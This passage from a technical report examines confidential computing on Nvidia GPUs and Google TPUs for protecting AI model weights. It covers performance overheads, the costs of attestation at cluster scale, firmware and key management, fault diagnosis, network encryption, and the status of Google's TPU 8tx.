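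| Copy to the GPU from ordinary memory | 19.2 GB per second | 15.0 GB per second |

Pinned memory stays at a fixed address so the GPU can fetch from it directly. Programmers normally use it because it is fast, but with protection on, it becomes slower than ordinary memory.

Encryption limits the speed of large copies. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 GB per second on a B200. Only about one CPU core at a time does the encryption for each GPU, so adding cores didn't help. They also found that Nvidia's driver manages its own bounce buffers for the GPU instead of using the general one in Linux, which suggests that any speed-up has to come from Nvidia.

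Once the data is inside the GPU, protection barely slows computation. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on a B300, which took 7.03 seconds with protection off and 7.04 seconds with it on. A test of the GPU's own memory showed a larger loss of speed, about 9%.

### Eight GPUs, with protection on and off

Verma and Drean tested one server with eight B300s and another with eight H200s, from the older Hopper generation. They ran the same model, software and workload with protection on and then off. They switched Nvidia's GPU protection and Intel's encryption of the CPU's memory together, so the results show their combined effect on speed.

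The inference tests measured the delay between tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. On Blackwell, protection added about 1% to this delay with software that Nvidia had adapted for confidential computing. With vLLM, a popular open-source program that lacked these changes, protection added about 30% when the GPUs were busy and over 100% when they were lightly used.

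The protection slows a busy server less. In a test of the large model Kimi K2.6 on all eight B300s, it made vLLM take 118% longer per token with a single short request, but only 49% longer with 32 long requests at once. The protection adds a roughly fixed delay to each step, and a busy server can spread that delay over more work.

The training tests involved fine-tuning existing models. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, while LoRA uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights.

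| Model | Server | Method | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Eight H200s | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Eight H200s | LoRA | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Eight B300s | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Eight B300s | LoRA | 29.7% |

LoRA suffers more because it gives the GPUs less arithmetic per step, while the CPU still has to send many of the same commands.

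Each of these tests ran inside one server, and none covered pretraining, the long first stage that builds a model from scratch and uses far more machines. Most settings had only one run. Asad and Grunseid found that single runs of a similar test varied by about two percentage points, so small differences between settings aren't reliable, though noise of that size can't explain losses of 20% or 30%. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI services, so they have an interest in making the technology look usable and in showing that it needs expert tuning.

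### Do other measurements agree?

Most of the other figures for inference also depend on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on one H100. Throughput fell by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, measured against the unprotected speed as in the other tests. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, protected speed. The wait for the first token grew by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

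Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more spare capacity. Verma and Drean found the opposite on a single H200, where protection reduced throughput by 8% for an 8-billion-weight Llama model but only 1% for a 70-billion-weight one. The two results are easier to reconcile if arithmetic per token matters more than model size. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, fewer than Mistral-7B uses, so the GPU does less arithmetic between transfers.

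Nvidia promises "nearly identical throughput" in its technical brief on Blackwell, but Verma and Drean point out that the brief contains no measurements to support this. Nvidia published measurements in July 2026 in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The company tested one large model on a B300 server at 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests.

| Test | Hardware | Software | Loss of inference throughput |
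|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Not stated | 15–18% |
| Verma and Drean | One B300 | vLLM | 11–22% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | vLLM | 30–57% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | vLLM, heavily loaded | 13–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang as released | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang, adapted | About 1% in most settings |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | SGLang, adapted | About 3% for long answers, 14% for short ones |
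| Nvidia | B300 server | SGLang, adapted | 1.0–7.5% |

Nvidia's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but the average loss across its 14 settings was 3.9%, so 96% would be more typical. Nvidia says it also measured the wait for the first token, but it left that out of the published table. Asad and Grunseid's results still support the main claim for well-adapted software. "Nearly identical" is a reasonable description of a 3% or 4% loss if the customer runs the same kind of software.

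Yin and Wang's tests show that the choice of workload can easily hide the slowdown from protection. When they limited a B300 to a low, steady rate of requests, protection reduced throughput by only 1.1% because the GPU had spare capacity. They made most of their measurements only once, during a short period of access to the machine, and they advise using their numbers only as evidence of large effects.

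Asad and Grunseid report a 10–13% speed loss when training on eight B200s, less than Verma and Drean found. They used Megatron, Nvidia's library for training large models, and models with about 40 billion weights. Their summary leaves out a run with FP8, a compact number format, in which each step took 24% longer, reducing throughput by about 20%. FP8 normally speeds up training, but in this test it was slightly slower than the standard format even with protection off, so the setup may have been poor. The two teams used different GPUs, models and training software, and neither set of tests shows which difference matters most. Nvidia's post has no training figures.

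### Why adapted software loses so little

At the end of each step, the GPU sends the token it produced back to the CPU. Normally the program requests this copy and prepares the next step while the copy takes place. With protection on, the same request makes the program wait until the copy is complete. The copy is tiny, but the GPU sits idle because its next step isn't ready. Asad and Grunseid saw GPU utilisation fall from 74% to 57% for this reason.

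The adapted programs give the copy to a separate thread, a part of the program that can wait without holding up the rest. Asad and Grunseid found that this change cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed.

Simpler changes can help too. By default, vLLM schedules its copies to overlap with other work, but protection prevents the overlap, so the extra scheduling brings no benefit. Yin and Wang turned it off with one setting and recovered 57% of the lost throughput. The same setting slows vLLM down when protection is off.

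Software can also reduce the slowdown by sending the GPU fewer commands. A feature called CUDA graphs records a sequence of GPU functions and then replays it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested a simplified model step with 181 functions. When the CPU started each function separately, protection made the step take 2.41 times as long. When they recorded the whole step as one graph, protection made it take only 4% longer.

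From such tests, they derived a rule of thumb:

extra time per step ≈ number of separate commands × 12 microseconds

vLLM already uses graphs but breaks them into pieces, so it still sends about 185 commands per step. The rule predicts 2.2 milliseconds of extra time, and they measured 2.28. It works less well for the simplified step with 181 separate functions, where it also predicts 2.2 milliseconds but the measured increase was 3.7. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a minimum.

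Adapted software can't remove the delay that protection adds to communication between GPUs. Verma and Drean found that protection adds 10–15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell and about as much on Hopper. Hopper doesn't encrypt the links between GPUs, so encryption can't be the main cause. Blackwell's protection also prevents the switches between GPUs from adding up partial results on the way, as they normally can. It treats the switches as untrusted, so they receive only encrypted numbers, which they can't add. The GPUs have to do the additions themselves and send more data. This design is safer than Hopper's, but it is one reason Blackwell can lose more speed.

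These results qualify Nvidia's promise that customers can use confidential computing without changing their code. Gu and colleagues also say the switch requires no changes to AI applications. That appears to be true in that existing programs run and give the right answers. But Nvidia makes the promise under the heading "No Code Changes" and says further down the same page only that "many supported workloads" need none. A company that uses an adapted version of SGLang may have nothing to rewrite, because Nvidia has already made the changes. A company with its own inference software has to find and fix these delays itself, or accept a performance loss that can exceed 30%.

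In June 2026, more than two years after the feature's general release, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the change to token copying was still not standard in released inference programs. Throughout that time, customers who turned the feature on could get much slower results than the hardware allowed. Verma and Drean expect Nvidia to move some of the fixes into its driver, which would help every program at once.

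### What a 21% loss costs a cluster of 10,000

Verma and Drean's full fine-tuning test on B300s showed a 21% loss of speed. If a cluster of 10,000 accelerators lost the same share, it would do the work of 7,900 unprotected ones. To restore the original speed, the operator would need 10,000 ÷ 0.79, or about 12,660 accelerators, which is about 27% more hardware. With the original 10,000, a 100-day training run would take about 127 days.

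The 2,660 extra accelerators cost about $80 million at $30,000 each, the H100 price that Baker and colleagues give. This excludes their servers, network and building, and newer accelerators may cost more. Renting the extra capacity costs about $23 million a year for each dollar of hourly rent per accelerator. Rental prices vary by region and can change quickly. Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*, reported in December that they had fallen in Asia.

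| Loss of speed | Work done by 10,000 accelerators | Accelerators needed | Cost of the extra ones at $30,000 each | Extra yearly rent for each $1 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 10,100 | $3 million | $0.9 million |
| 3% | 9,700 | 10,310 | $9 million | $2.7 million |
| 12% | 8,800 | 11,360 | $41 million | $12 million |
| 21% | 7,900 | 12,660 | $80 million | $23 million |
| 32% | 6,800 | 14,710 | $141 million | $41 million |

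Protection doesn't make each GPU use more power. Asad and Grunseid found that protected GPUs often drew slightly less, because they spent more time waiting. But an operator that adds 2,660 accelerators needs power for them, which a full data centre may not be able to supply.

### Would a whole cluster lose the same share?

If a model fits in one server, an operator can run a separate copy on each server. The servers then hardly need to exchange data, so the protection would probably slow 1,000 of them by about the same percentage as one.

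Training across many servers is different because the slow CPU–GPU path becomes part of the route between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid confirmed in June 2026 that confidential computing still blocked GPUDirect RDMA, so data could not go straight from a GPU to the network card. AI servers often have a 400-gigabit network card for each GPU. Each card can carry about 50 GB per second, while the encrypted path carries about 10. If each GPU had to send 20 GB during a training step, the transfer would take at least 2 seconds instead of 0.4. The actual loss, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure, would depend on how much of that time the training software could overlap with arithmetic.

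Nvidia's *Sizing and Performance* tells customers to determine their final performance figures on the system they plan to use. It excludes inference across several servers on platforms that don't support confidential computing at that scale.

The slowdown can increase sharply even within one server. Asad and Grunseid found that the extra time per command rose from 12 microseconds on one B200 to about 31 in an eight-GPU group. Verma and Drean saw a similar jump on Blackwell, but not on Hopper, and could not explain it. They also found that, with four requests running, Kimi K2.6 kept 64% of its speed when split over four GPUs and 43% when split over eight. Operators can avoid some of this slowdown by not splitting a model over more GPUs than necessary. In Asad and Grunseid's adapted setup, a model on four B200s lost 1.5% of its speed and still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight.

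Protection also slows model loading, which matters whenever an operator restarts a server or changes the model on it. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-weight model into a protected B300 with vLLM's usual method. They cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that sends data over several protected channels at once. According to Wang and colleagues, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) also found that switching between models was slower with protection on.

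Newer hardware could raise or lower the speed penalty. Faster GPUs finish their arithmetic sooner, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of each step. Yin and Wang measured losses of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, with the same workload and similar software. The TDISP standard would remove the bounce buffer, and if the network cards supported it too, GPUDirect RDMA could work under protection. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin rack offers near-unencrypted performance, but that claim covers only a single rack.

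### How much loss would operators accept?

Wang and colleagues advise operators to reserve 15–25% extra capacity for confidential inference on a single H100. This planning figure doesn't show that operators are willing to pay for that capacity. Tinfoil accepts the overhead on every token it serves, but it sells privacy.

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that acceptable price increases are typically limited to 1–2%, though high-level support could justify 20%. If the cost of a data centre rises in proportion to the number of accelerators, the 1–3% loss for well-adapted inference is close to the typical limit. Asad and Grunseid's 10–13% loss in training would need high-level support. Verma and Drean's losses of 18–32% would require 22–48% more computing, which exceeds even the 20% limit.

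## Why is a feature that works on one server hard to run on thousands?

An operator that accepts the lost speed still has to keep the protection working on thousands of machines. In a large training run, all of them have to work at the same time, so a check that almost never fails on one server can stop a big cluster several times a day. The protection also adds routine work and removes some of the tools engineers use to find faults.

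### One failed GPU stops the run

Most large training runs are synchronous. In each step, every accelerator processes its share of the data and calculates gradients, the numbers that show how the weights should change. The accelerators then combine their gradients, update the weights and begin the next step together. One slow accelerator delays all the others. If one fails, the whole job normally stops and restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and training state.

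Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 54-day period in which training on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. About 78% of these stops had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Another 47 stops were planned, for instance to upgrade firmware. The cluster still spent over 90% of its time on useful training, because software handled nearly all the restarts. Staff had to do significant work by hand only three times.

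Reliability has improved since the Llama 3 run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8, at eight GPUs per server, so the rate fell by roughly 40%. But the later job was twice as large, so it still stopped about nine times a day. It spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

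Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. At the 32,000-GPU job's failure rate per server, it would have one about every 50 minutes, so their estimate implies that each server would also fail more often. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that network link failures alone would stop a job of this size within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. That looks pessimistic, because at the same rate the 32,000-GPU job would have had about 18 link failures a day. This is twice its daily number of interruptions from all causes, and switches and cables caused only 5% of those interruptions.

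Restarting 100,000 GPUs after a failure takes about ten minutes, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the others keep training. This raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

A security mechanism can increase lost time by causing extra stops or lengthening each restart. In the ordinary synchronous design, each minute added to the restart of a 100,000-GPU job reduces useful time by another 5.6 percentage points.

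### How often would a false alarm stop the job?

Suppose that every accelerator has to pass an attestation check before the job can start, and that a healthy one sometimes fails because a message gets lost or a busy server answers too late. If each of N accelerators wrongly fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The table uses p = 1 in 100,000. This figure is only an illustration, as operators do not seem to publish their real rates.

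| Accelerators | Chance of a false alarm in one round of checks | After one retry, if causes are random | After one retry, if 10% of false alarms have a lasting cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.008% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 504 | 0.5% | Under 0.001% | 0.05% |
| 16,384 | 15% | Under 0.001% | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.001% | 9.5% |

An engineer testing the check on a single eight-GPU server would see one false alarm in about 12,500 rounds, and would probably call it reliable. With hourly checks and no retries, the same check would stop a cluster of 16,384 accelerators three to four times a day, in addition to about eight unexpected stops a day from other causes. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would stop about 15 times a day because of the check. To reduce the chance of a false alarm there to 1% per round, each device could wrongly fail only about once in 10 million checks.

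In the worst case, the system repeats the whole restart after any failed check. A 100,000-GPU job would then need 2.7 attempts on average, or about 27 minutes. Ordinary failures come every 18 minutes, so the job would hardly train at all.

Repeating only the failed check takes much less work. If the causes are random, the chance that a device wrongly fails twice in a row is 1 in 10 billion. Retries do little to weaken a signature check, because a forged signature remains invalid when checked again. But they give more chances to an attacker who disturbs a chip's power supply while it checks a signature, a known attack on secure boot that Petrie and Aarne describe. Operators should therefore limit and record retries.

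A retry doesn't help if the cause persists, such as when someone forgot to add a new firmware version to the approved list. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster where lasting causes were common among ordinary faults. The cluster's software made 73 automatic restart attempts in 12 series, and only four series got the job running again. The sample is small and covers training jobs, not attestation.

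The operator needs spare machines to replace those with lasting faults. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use. False alarms alone would require a far smaller proportion of spares. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would average one false alarm per round, and five spare servers would be enough in more than 99.9% of rounds. But the spares must already be running approved firmware and have passed their own checks. Salpekar and colleagues found that getting a replacement could take up to five minutes if the job first returned all its GPUs to Meta's internal cloud, and much less if they had reserved a few GPUs as standbys.

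Retries and spares don't help if the fault is in something that every device depends on, such as Nvidia's certificate revocation service. If a service like this worked 99.9% of the time and the cluster restarted every 18 minutes, a restart would hit an outage about once every 12 days, and all 100,000 devices would fail together. An operator can keep a local copy of the revocation list, but then has to decide how old the copy may be.

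In some proposed mechanisms, a false alarm would do permanent damage. One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is to keep false alarms rare. For guarantees about future use, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator if someone tampers with it. If each enclosure had a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of disabling its accelerator by mistake, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one accelerator a day on average. At $30,000 each, that is about $11 million a year.

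### Firmware, keys and repaired servers

After any update to firmware, drivers or the server's kernel, Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires the operator to update the approved list of software fingerprints before the key service releases production keys. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* specifies versions for about a dozen pieces of software, from Kubernetes (which assigns programs to servers) to the kernel inside the virtual machine.

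An operator can't update thousands of servers in the same instant, so for a while the fleet runs two versions. A safe update has four steps:

1. Engineers test the new version on a few servers and record its fingerprints.
2. They add these to the approved list and leave the old ones there.
3. They take a small batch of servers out of use, update them, and readmit those that pass attestation. They repeat this for every batch.
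4. They remove the old fingerprints from the list.

If they skip the second step, every updated server fails its check. If they forget the fourth, an attacker can reinstall the old version, including any flaws the update was meant to fix. A check could also fail a healthy server if it runs while the server's switches are being updated. Nvidia publishes a single set of reference values for a pair of switches because it expects both to run the same firmware except briefly during updates.

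A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers. Updating them in batches of 125, at an hour per batch, takes about four days. A training job needs all its servers throughout, so the operator must keep 125 spares and swap them with servers in use whenever the job restarts. Training hardware is new and needs frequent firmware updates and urgent security patches, according to *TrainMover* (2024). Meta's planned stops show that an operator can maintain a cluster during a long run, if it accepts almost one extra interruption a day.

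Operators cannot always undo a firmware update. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, Hopper servers that use the security features cannot go back to version 1.7.1 or earlier once they have moved to 1.8.0. Blocking old versions is good for security, but it takes away operators' usual remedy for a bad update. With version 1.6.0, for example, a GPU in the protected eight-GPU mode could disappear from the server during start-up.

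Encryption keys need regular renewal too. In August 2025, Nvidia's eight-GPU Hopper mode required restarting a virtual machine to renew them. This briefly interrupts a single inference server, but in a synchronous job it stops every other server as well. The operator can avoid extra stops by renewing all the keys when the job restarts for another reason, but in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, 12,500 servers then request keys at the same time. In Nvidia's design, each server checks its own GPUs, which spreads out most of the work. Even so, a key service that handled 100 servers per second would add about two minutes to each restart, which would reduce the share of time spent on useful work by 11 percentage points.

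Servers also need keys to encrypt the data they exchange. A separate key for every pair of 12,500 servers would mean 78 million keys, though each server exchanges data with only some of the others. One shared key would be simpler, but a thief who extracted it from any server could read all the traffic, and the operator would have to replace it everywhere after removing a suspect machine. *C8s* (2026) proposes automating some of this key management on Kubernetes. Each server submits combined evidence about its CPU and GPUs to a central service, and the servers communicate over encrypted connections tied to attestation.

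Repairs keep changing the machines in a cluster. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that hardware fails at a rate of 2–5% a month and that many failures need repair by the vendor. If that means 2–5% of servers, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have to readmit 8 to 21 each day. A repaired server may have a new GPU, network card or motherboard, each with its own identity and whatever firmware the factory installed. The server has to be in the approved state before it can rejoin the cluster.

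The technology company Razor ran into this problem when it built a confidential cluster for a client. Its servers had trouble booting with Intel's TDX turned on until engineers from Razor, Intel and the server maker Supermicro found the right firmware for the motherboards and GPUs. Razor then wrote a program that checks every relevant component and allows deployment only if the server passes. Some servers would go through such a program repeatedly. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a training job.

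### Finding faults without looking inside

Engineers diagnose faults by inspecting running machines, which confidential computing is designed to prevent. In confidential mode, Nvidia's GPUs turn off their performance counters and their JTAG port, which hardware engineers use to examine a chip, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Technicians normally manage a server remotely through a small separate computer on its motherboard, but in confidential mode this computer gets only basic health data from the GPU. According to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes, the company's profiling tools did not work in the eight-GPU Hopper mode, and a standard function for timing work on the GPU was unavailable in any confidential mode.

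Nvidia's developer mode turns the counters back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so a strict key service doesn't release the real weights to it. Engineers then have to reproduce the fault on spare machines, using weights that don't need protection.

A fault is difficult to find if it appears only at full size. Lablup's cluster had a storage bottleneck with 60 servers that had not appeared in tests with two to four. To find it, five organisations, including Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage company VAST Data, worked from one shared set of measurements. The owner of a secret model might not want to give all five that much information about its training run.

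Some faults can be traced only by someone who can read the weights. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers after investigations lasting from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 consecutive weights out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values, and the engineers worked out which server had held them. If the weights were inside protected virtual machines, a developer running its own cluster could still trace such faults with tools inside those machines, but a cloud company's staff could not, although they may know the hardware best.

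Routine monitoring matters even more, because many faults trigger no obvious alert. *Mycroft* (2025) describes jobs that hang this way, leaving GPUs idle until someone notices. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), regular inspections detected a missing GPU within 10 seconds, while waiting for the training software to time out took about 10 minutes. If each unexpected interruption of the Llama 3 run had lasted 10 minutes longer, Meta would have lost another 5% of its training time.

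Confidential mode would leave some such inspections working, since many of them check network cards, switches and the operating system. But operators may lose some familiar tools. Nvidia's reference architecture for confidential containers lists DCGM, the company's standard program for monitoring GPUs, in the software for ordinary servers but not for confidential ones.

Some monitoring could move inside the protected area. Meta's fault-finding tool collects data every 5 to 20 seconds from the software that handles communication between GPUs. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 faults, it identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time. A similar tool could probably run inside confidential virtual machines, because the developer controls that software and the data take up less than a megabyte per GPU in the server's ordinary memory. Someone would still have to decide which results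 may leave the virtual machines, because detailed timings can reveal how a model works.

### Why is traffic between servers harder to protect?

Nvidia makes the GPUs inside a server, the links between them and the switches, and its Vera Rubin design extends this to a whole rack. Traffic between racks also passes through network cards, cables, switches and storage, often from several companies.

The network card is the first obstacle, because confidential computing blocks its direct access to GPU memory (GPUDirect RDMA). To restore that access safely, the GPU has to verify the card's identity and firmware, and data has to be encrypted both on the link between them and before it goes out onto the network. Petrie and Aarne thought Nvidia might have to change this restriction anyway, to make confidential computing efficient across servers. In a 2025 talk reported by Superuser, the Nvidia engineer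 Zvonko Kaiser said the company was working with others on attestation that would also cover network cards and storage.

The encryption also has to keep up with the network. Each server in Lablup's cluster has eight 400-gigabit ports for traffic between GPUs, which can carry 400 GB per second in total. Asad and Grunseid measured software encryption at about 10 GB per second per CPU core. At that speed, a server would need 40 cores to encrypt its outgoing data at the network's full speed, and about as many again for incoming data. Fast training therefore needs encryption circuits in the network card or the GPU.

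Encryption circuits add a small delay, which matters less over long distances, where messages already take longer. In Meta's network, messages between GPUs in different racks take at least 7 times as long as messages within a rack, and those between buildings take about 30 times as long. Meta keeps the GPUs that exchange the most delay-sensitive traffic close together, and sends only the gradients exchanged between replicas between buildings. The cables between buildings are among the easiest places to tap. Encrypting those links first would add a lot of protection with little loss of speed, though the data would still be exposed inside each building.

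Switches can't read data that stay encrypted all the way from one server to another. But a hostile switch could still record how much data each pair of servers exchanges, or stop the job by dropping messages, and operators have few ways of noticing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reports that accelerator networks lack the inspection points that security standards assume, and that ordinary monitoring may not be feasible at their speeds. It also warns that an attacker who gets into the management network can spread across the whole cluster. Confidential computing limits what such an attacker can read, but can't stop them from turning machines off.

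Checkpoints are a particular risk because each one is a portable copy of the model. Lablup counted 523 checkpoint events in 55 days. Each server has to encrypt its part of the checkpoint before sending it to storage. The keys have to remain available if that server fails, or the operator could lose weeks of training.

Encryption need not slow checkpoint reloading much. When Lablup's cluster reloaded a checkpoint, its 60 servers read about 150 GB per second in total, or 2.5 GB per second each, well below the speed of the encrypted path to a single GPU. Encryption would be a bigger problem for Meta's faster recovery method, in which a restarted replica has only tens of seconds to fetch the current weights directly from GPUs in other replicas. Sending all that data through the CPU for encryption could use up much of the time the method saves.

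### From a pilot to a whole cluster

Operators usually introduce unproven technology on a few machines, expand gradually and make sure they can undo the change. Superuser's article recommends this for confidential containers. The operator first tries its existing programs on a small group of servers, checks the drivers and the paths to the GPUs, and then turns on attestation for sensitive work. Nvidia's software lets the operator roll out confidential mode partially by labeling which servers should use it. An older version of the instructions, Nvidia's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata*, requires the operator to clear all work from a server before changing its mode, and the change resets the GPU.

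This approach suits inference because the servers work independently. A false alarm on one server out of 12,500 removes less than 0.01% of capacity, and the other servers keep answering requests. The operator can send a small share of requests to protected servers and move those requests back to ordinary servers if something goes wrong.

Training is harder to convert in stages. If a tenth of the servers in a run are unprotected, a thief can take at least part of the model from them. The operator can protect a complete small run before trying a larger one, but may hit new problems at each size, as Lablup did.

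New accelerators are hard to run at scale even without added security features. The developers of Solar Open, the model being trained on Lablup's cluster, were early users of the B200, and some of the software they needed did not yet support the chip. When they went from 16 to 60 servers, training speed (presumably per GPU) fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, and they had to adjust the software to restore it. At one point, the data took more than eight hours to load before training could start. A team with these problems has good reason to leave optional security features off at first. Once the cluster works, turning them on means changing a system that people depend on.

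Published examples of confidential computing on GPUs are mostly small or concern inference. In September 2025, only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered protected H100s for production use, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*. The European cloud company Verda now sells protected servers with eight B200s or B300s. Training across several servers is still on its roadmap, and Verda's *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads* calls this "a hard problem that the industry is still solving". Superuser's article, however, says that Blackwell extends protection to jobs on several servers. That may be possible over the slow route through the CPU, but GPUDirect RDMA was still blocked in June 2026, so Verda's description seems more accurate for large training runs.

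No one appears to have published an account of using attestation or confidential computing across thousands of accelerators in a single training job. Apple, Google and Meta may protect that many for inference, where they can check each server separately. A company that had done it for training might well not disclose it, but it would have had to develop its own solution for the network or accept much slower training.

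## How have companies that design their own accelerators fared?

Google took two and a half years to get from naming confidential TPUs as a security measure to announcing one, although it should be able to move faster than Nvidia. Nvidia depends on CPU makers, cloud companies and Linux developers to support its security features. Google has fewer others to wait for because it designs its own accelerators, writes the software for them and runs them in its own data centres. It designed its first TPUs more than a decade ago and trains its Gemini models on them.

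### Google's route to a confidential TPU

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" under its highest security level, according to elsiejang1. The framework treated this level as roughly equal to RAND's SL5, at which generally no one should have access to the weights, even if several employees agree to allow it.

In October 2025, a Google representative at a workshop told elsiejang1 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. The representative pointed out that Google's cloud offered Nvidia GPUs with the feature, and said that more demand might get it onto the TPU roadmap. The framework had come out 17 months earlier, so DeepMind's own interest had apparently not been enough to get it there.

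The answer surprised elsiejang1, who had read two blog posts suggesting that Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, already had the feature. Baker and colleagues had also counted Google among the companies that had implemented or announced some form of it. Ironwood does have a root of trust, secure boot and protected testing functions, which are easy to mistake for the full feature.

Google launched Private AI Compute the following month, which runs Gemini models in the cloud for features on people's phones. It uses hardened TPU servers. Hardening a server means closing off the usual ways into it, such as administrators' remote access. This can keep out most insiders even if the accelerator has no TEE, but it protects less against someone who can open the server and probe the hardware.

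Google announced TPU 8tx on 9 November 2026. Google's Mark Lohmeyer said it brought hardware-enforced confidential computing "to cloud TPUs for the first time", as Gibson (2026) reports in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the system as "coming soon", along with TPU 8t and TPU 8i, which Google had announced in April. The 8tx was therefore at stage one, and Google had given no shipping date.

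### What is a TPU 8tx?

A TPU needs a host, a server with an ordinary CPU that prepares data and sends the TPU its work. Hosts for the 8t and 8i use Axion, an Arm processor that Google designed. The 8tx has the same accelerator silicon as the 8t, but its hosts use AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. The 8tx also connects its TPUs with the 8i's lower-latency network.

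Google's 8tx is better described as a new system built around an existing chip, although Dotson (2026) calls it a new chip in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*. Google therefore avoids paying for another accelerator design. The company says its modular approach can produce specialised systems in months instead of years.

*AMD extends Epyc across AI infrastructure* (Peddie, 2026) summarises AMD's account of the protection. The AMD processor encrypts the host's memory, and the system checks a TPU's identity and security settings before letting it read that memory. Prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and during transfers, and hardware isolation protects them while the TPU processes them.

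This sequence resembles TDISP, the standard that lets an accelerator into a confidential virtual machine's trusted environment. If Google uses TDISP or something similar, the 8tx needs no bounce buffer, which would make Google's claim of a near-zero performance penalty more plausible. Google also controls the compiler that turns most AI programs into TPU instructions, so it could remove many delays for all its customers at once. But the performance claim needs independent tests, as Nvidia's similar promise did.

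AMD describes data on the TPU as isolated, not encrypted. The H100 also isolates data without encrypting it, and it fell short of SL4. AMD's wording also leaves unclear whether "transfers" includes the links between TPUs or only those between a TPU and its host. Peddie advises buyers to ask Google for the threat model, attestation process, firmware policy and details of who holds the keys.

Google designed the 8tx for confidential inference and says it is also good for small-scale training. Peddie lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) among its uses. For large-scale pretraining, Google offers the 8t, in groups of up to 9,600 chips with Axion hosts. The 8tx can therefore protect a finished Gemini model that runs on it, but the clusters that first produce the weights would need other protection. This meets only part of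 the aim of DeepMind's framework, which was to secure the weights.

### Was the chip missing, or the host?

The visible difference in security between the 8t and the 8tx is the host. This suggests that the 8t's silicon already had the necessary security features but lacked a host CPU that could work with them.

The dates support this view. Google announced the 8t in April 2026, only six months after the workshop, which is barely enough time for two fabrication runs. The design was therefore almost certainly frozen before the Google representative spoke. If the 8tx relies on special circuits in the TPU, Google's engineers had probably already added them. The remark about the roadmap may have concerned a product that customers could buy, or the representative may not have been free to discuss future chips.

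However, the host can't explain the whole delay. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* presents the 8t and 8i as the first TPUs to run on Google's own Arm hosts, so earlier generations presumably used Intel or AMD processors. Google's cloud already offered confidential virtual machines on both. If a suitable CPU had been enough, Google could have offered confidential Ironwood systems. Probably either the older TPUs lacked some necessary circuits or Google had not written the software to connect them safely. The switch to Arm-based Axion hosts then created a second obstacle.

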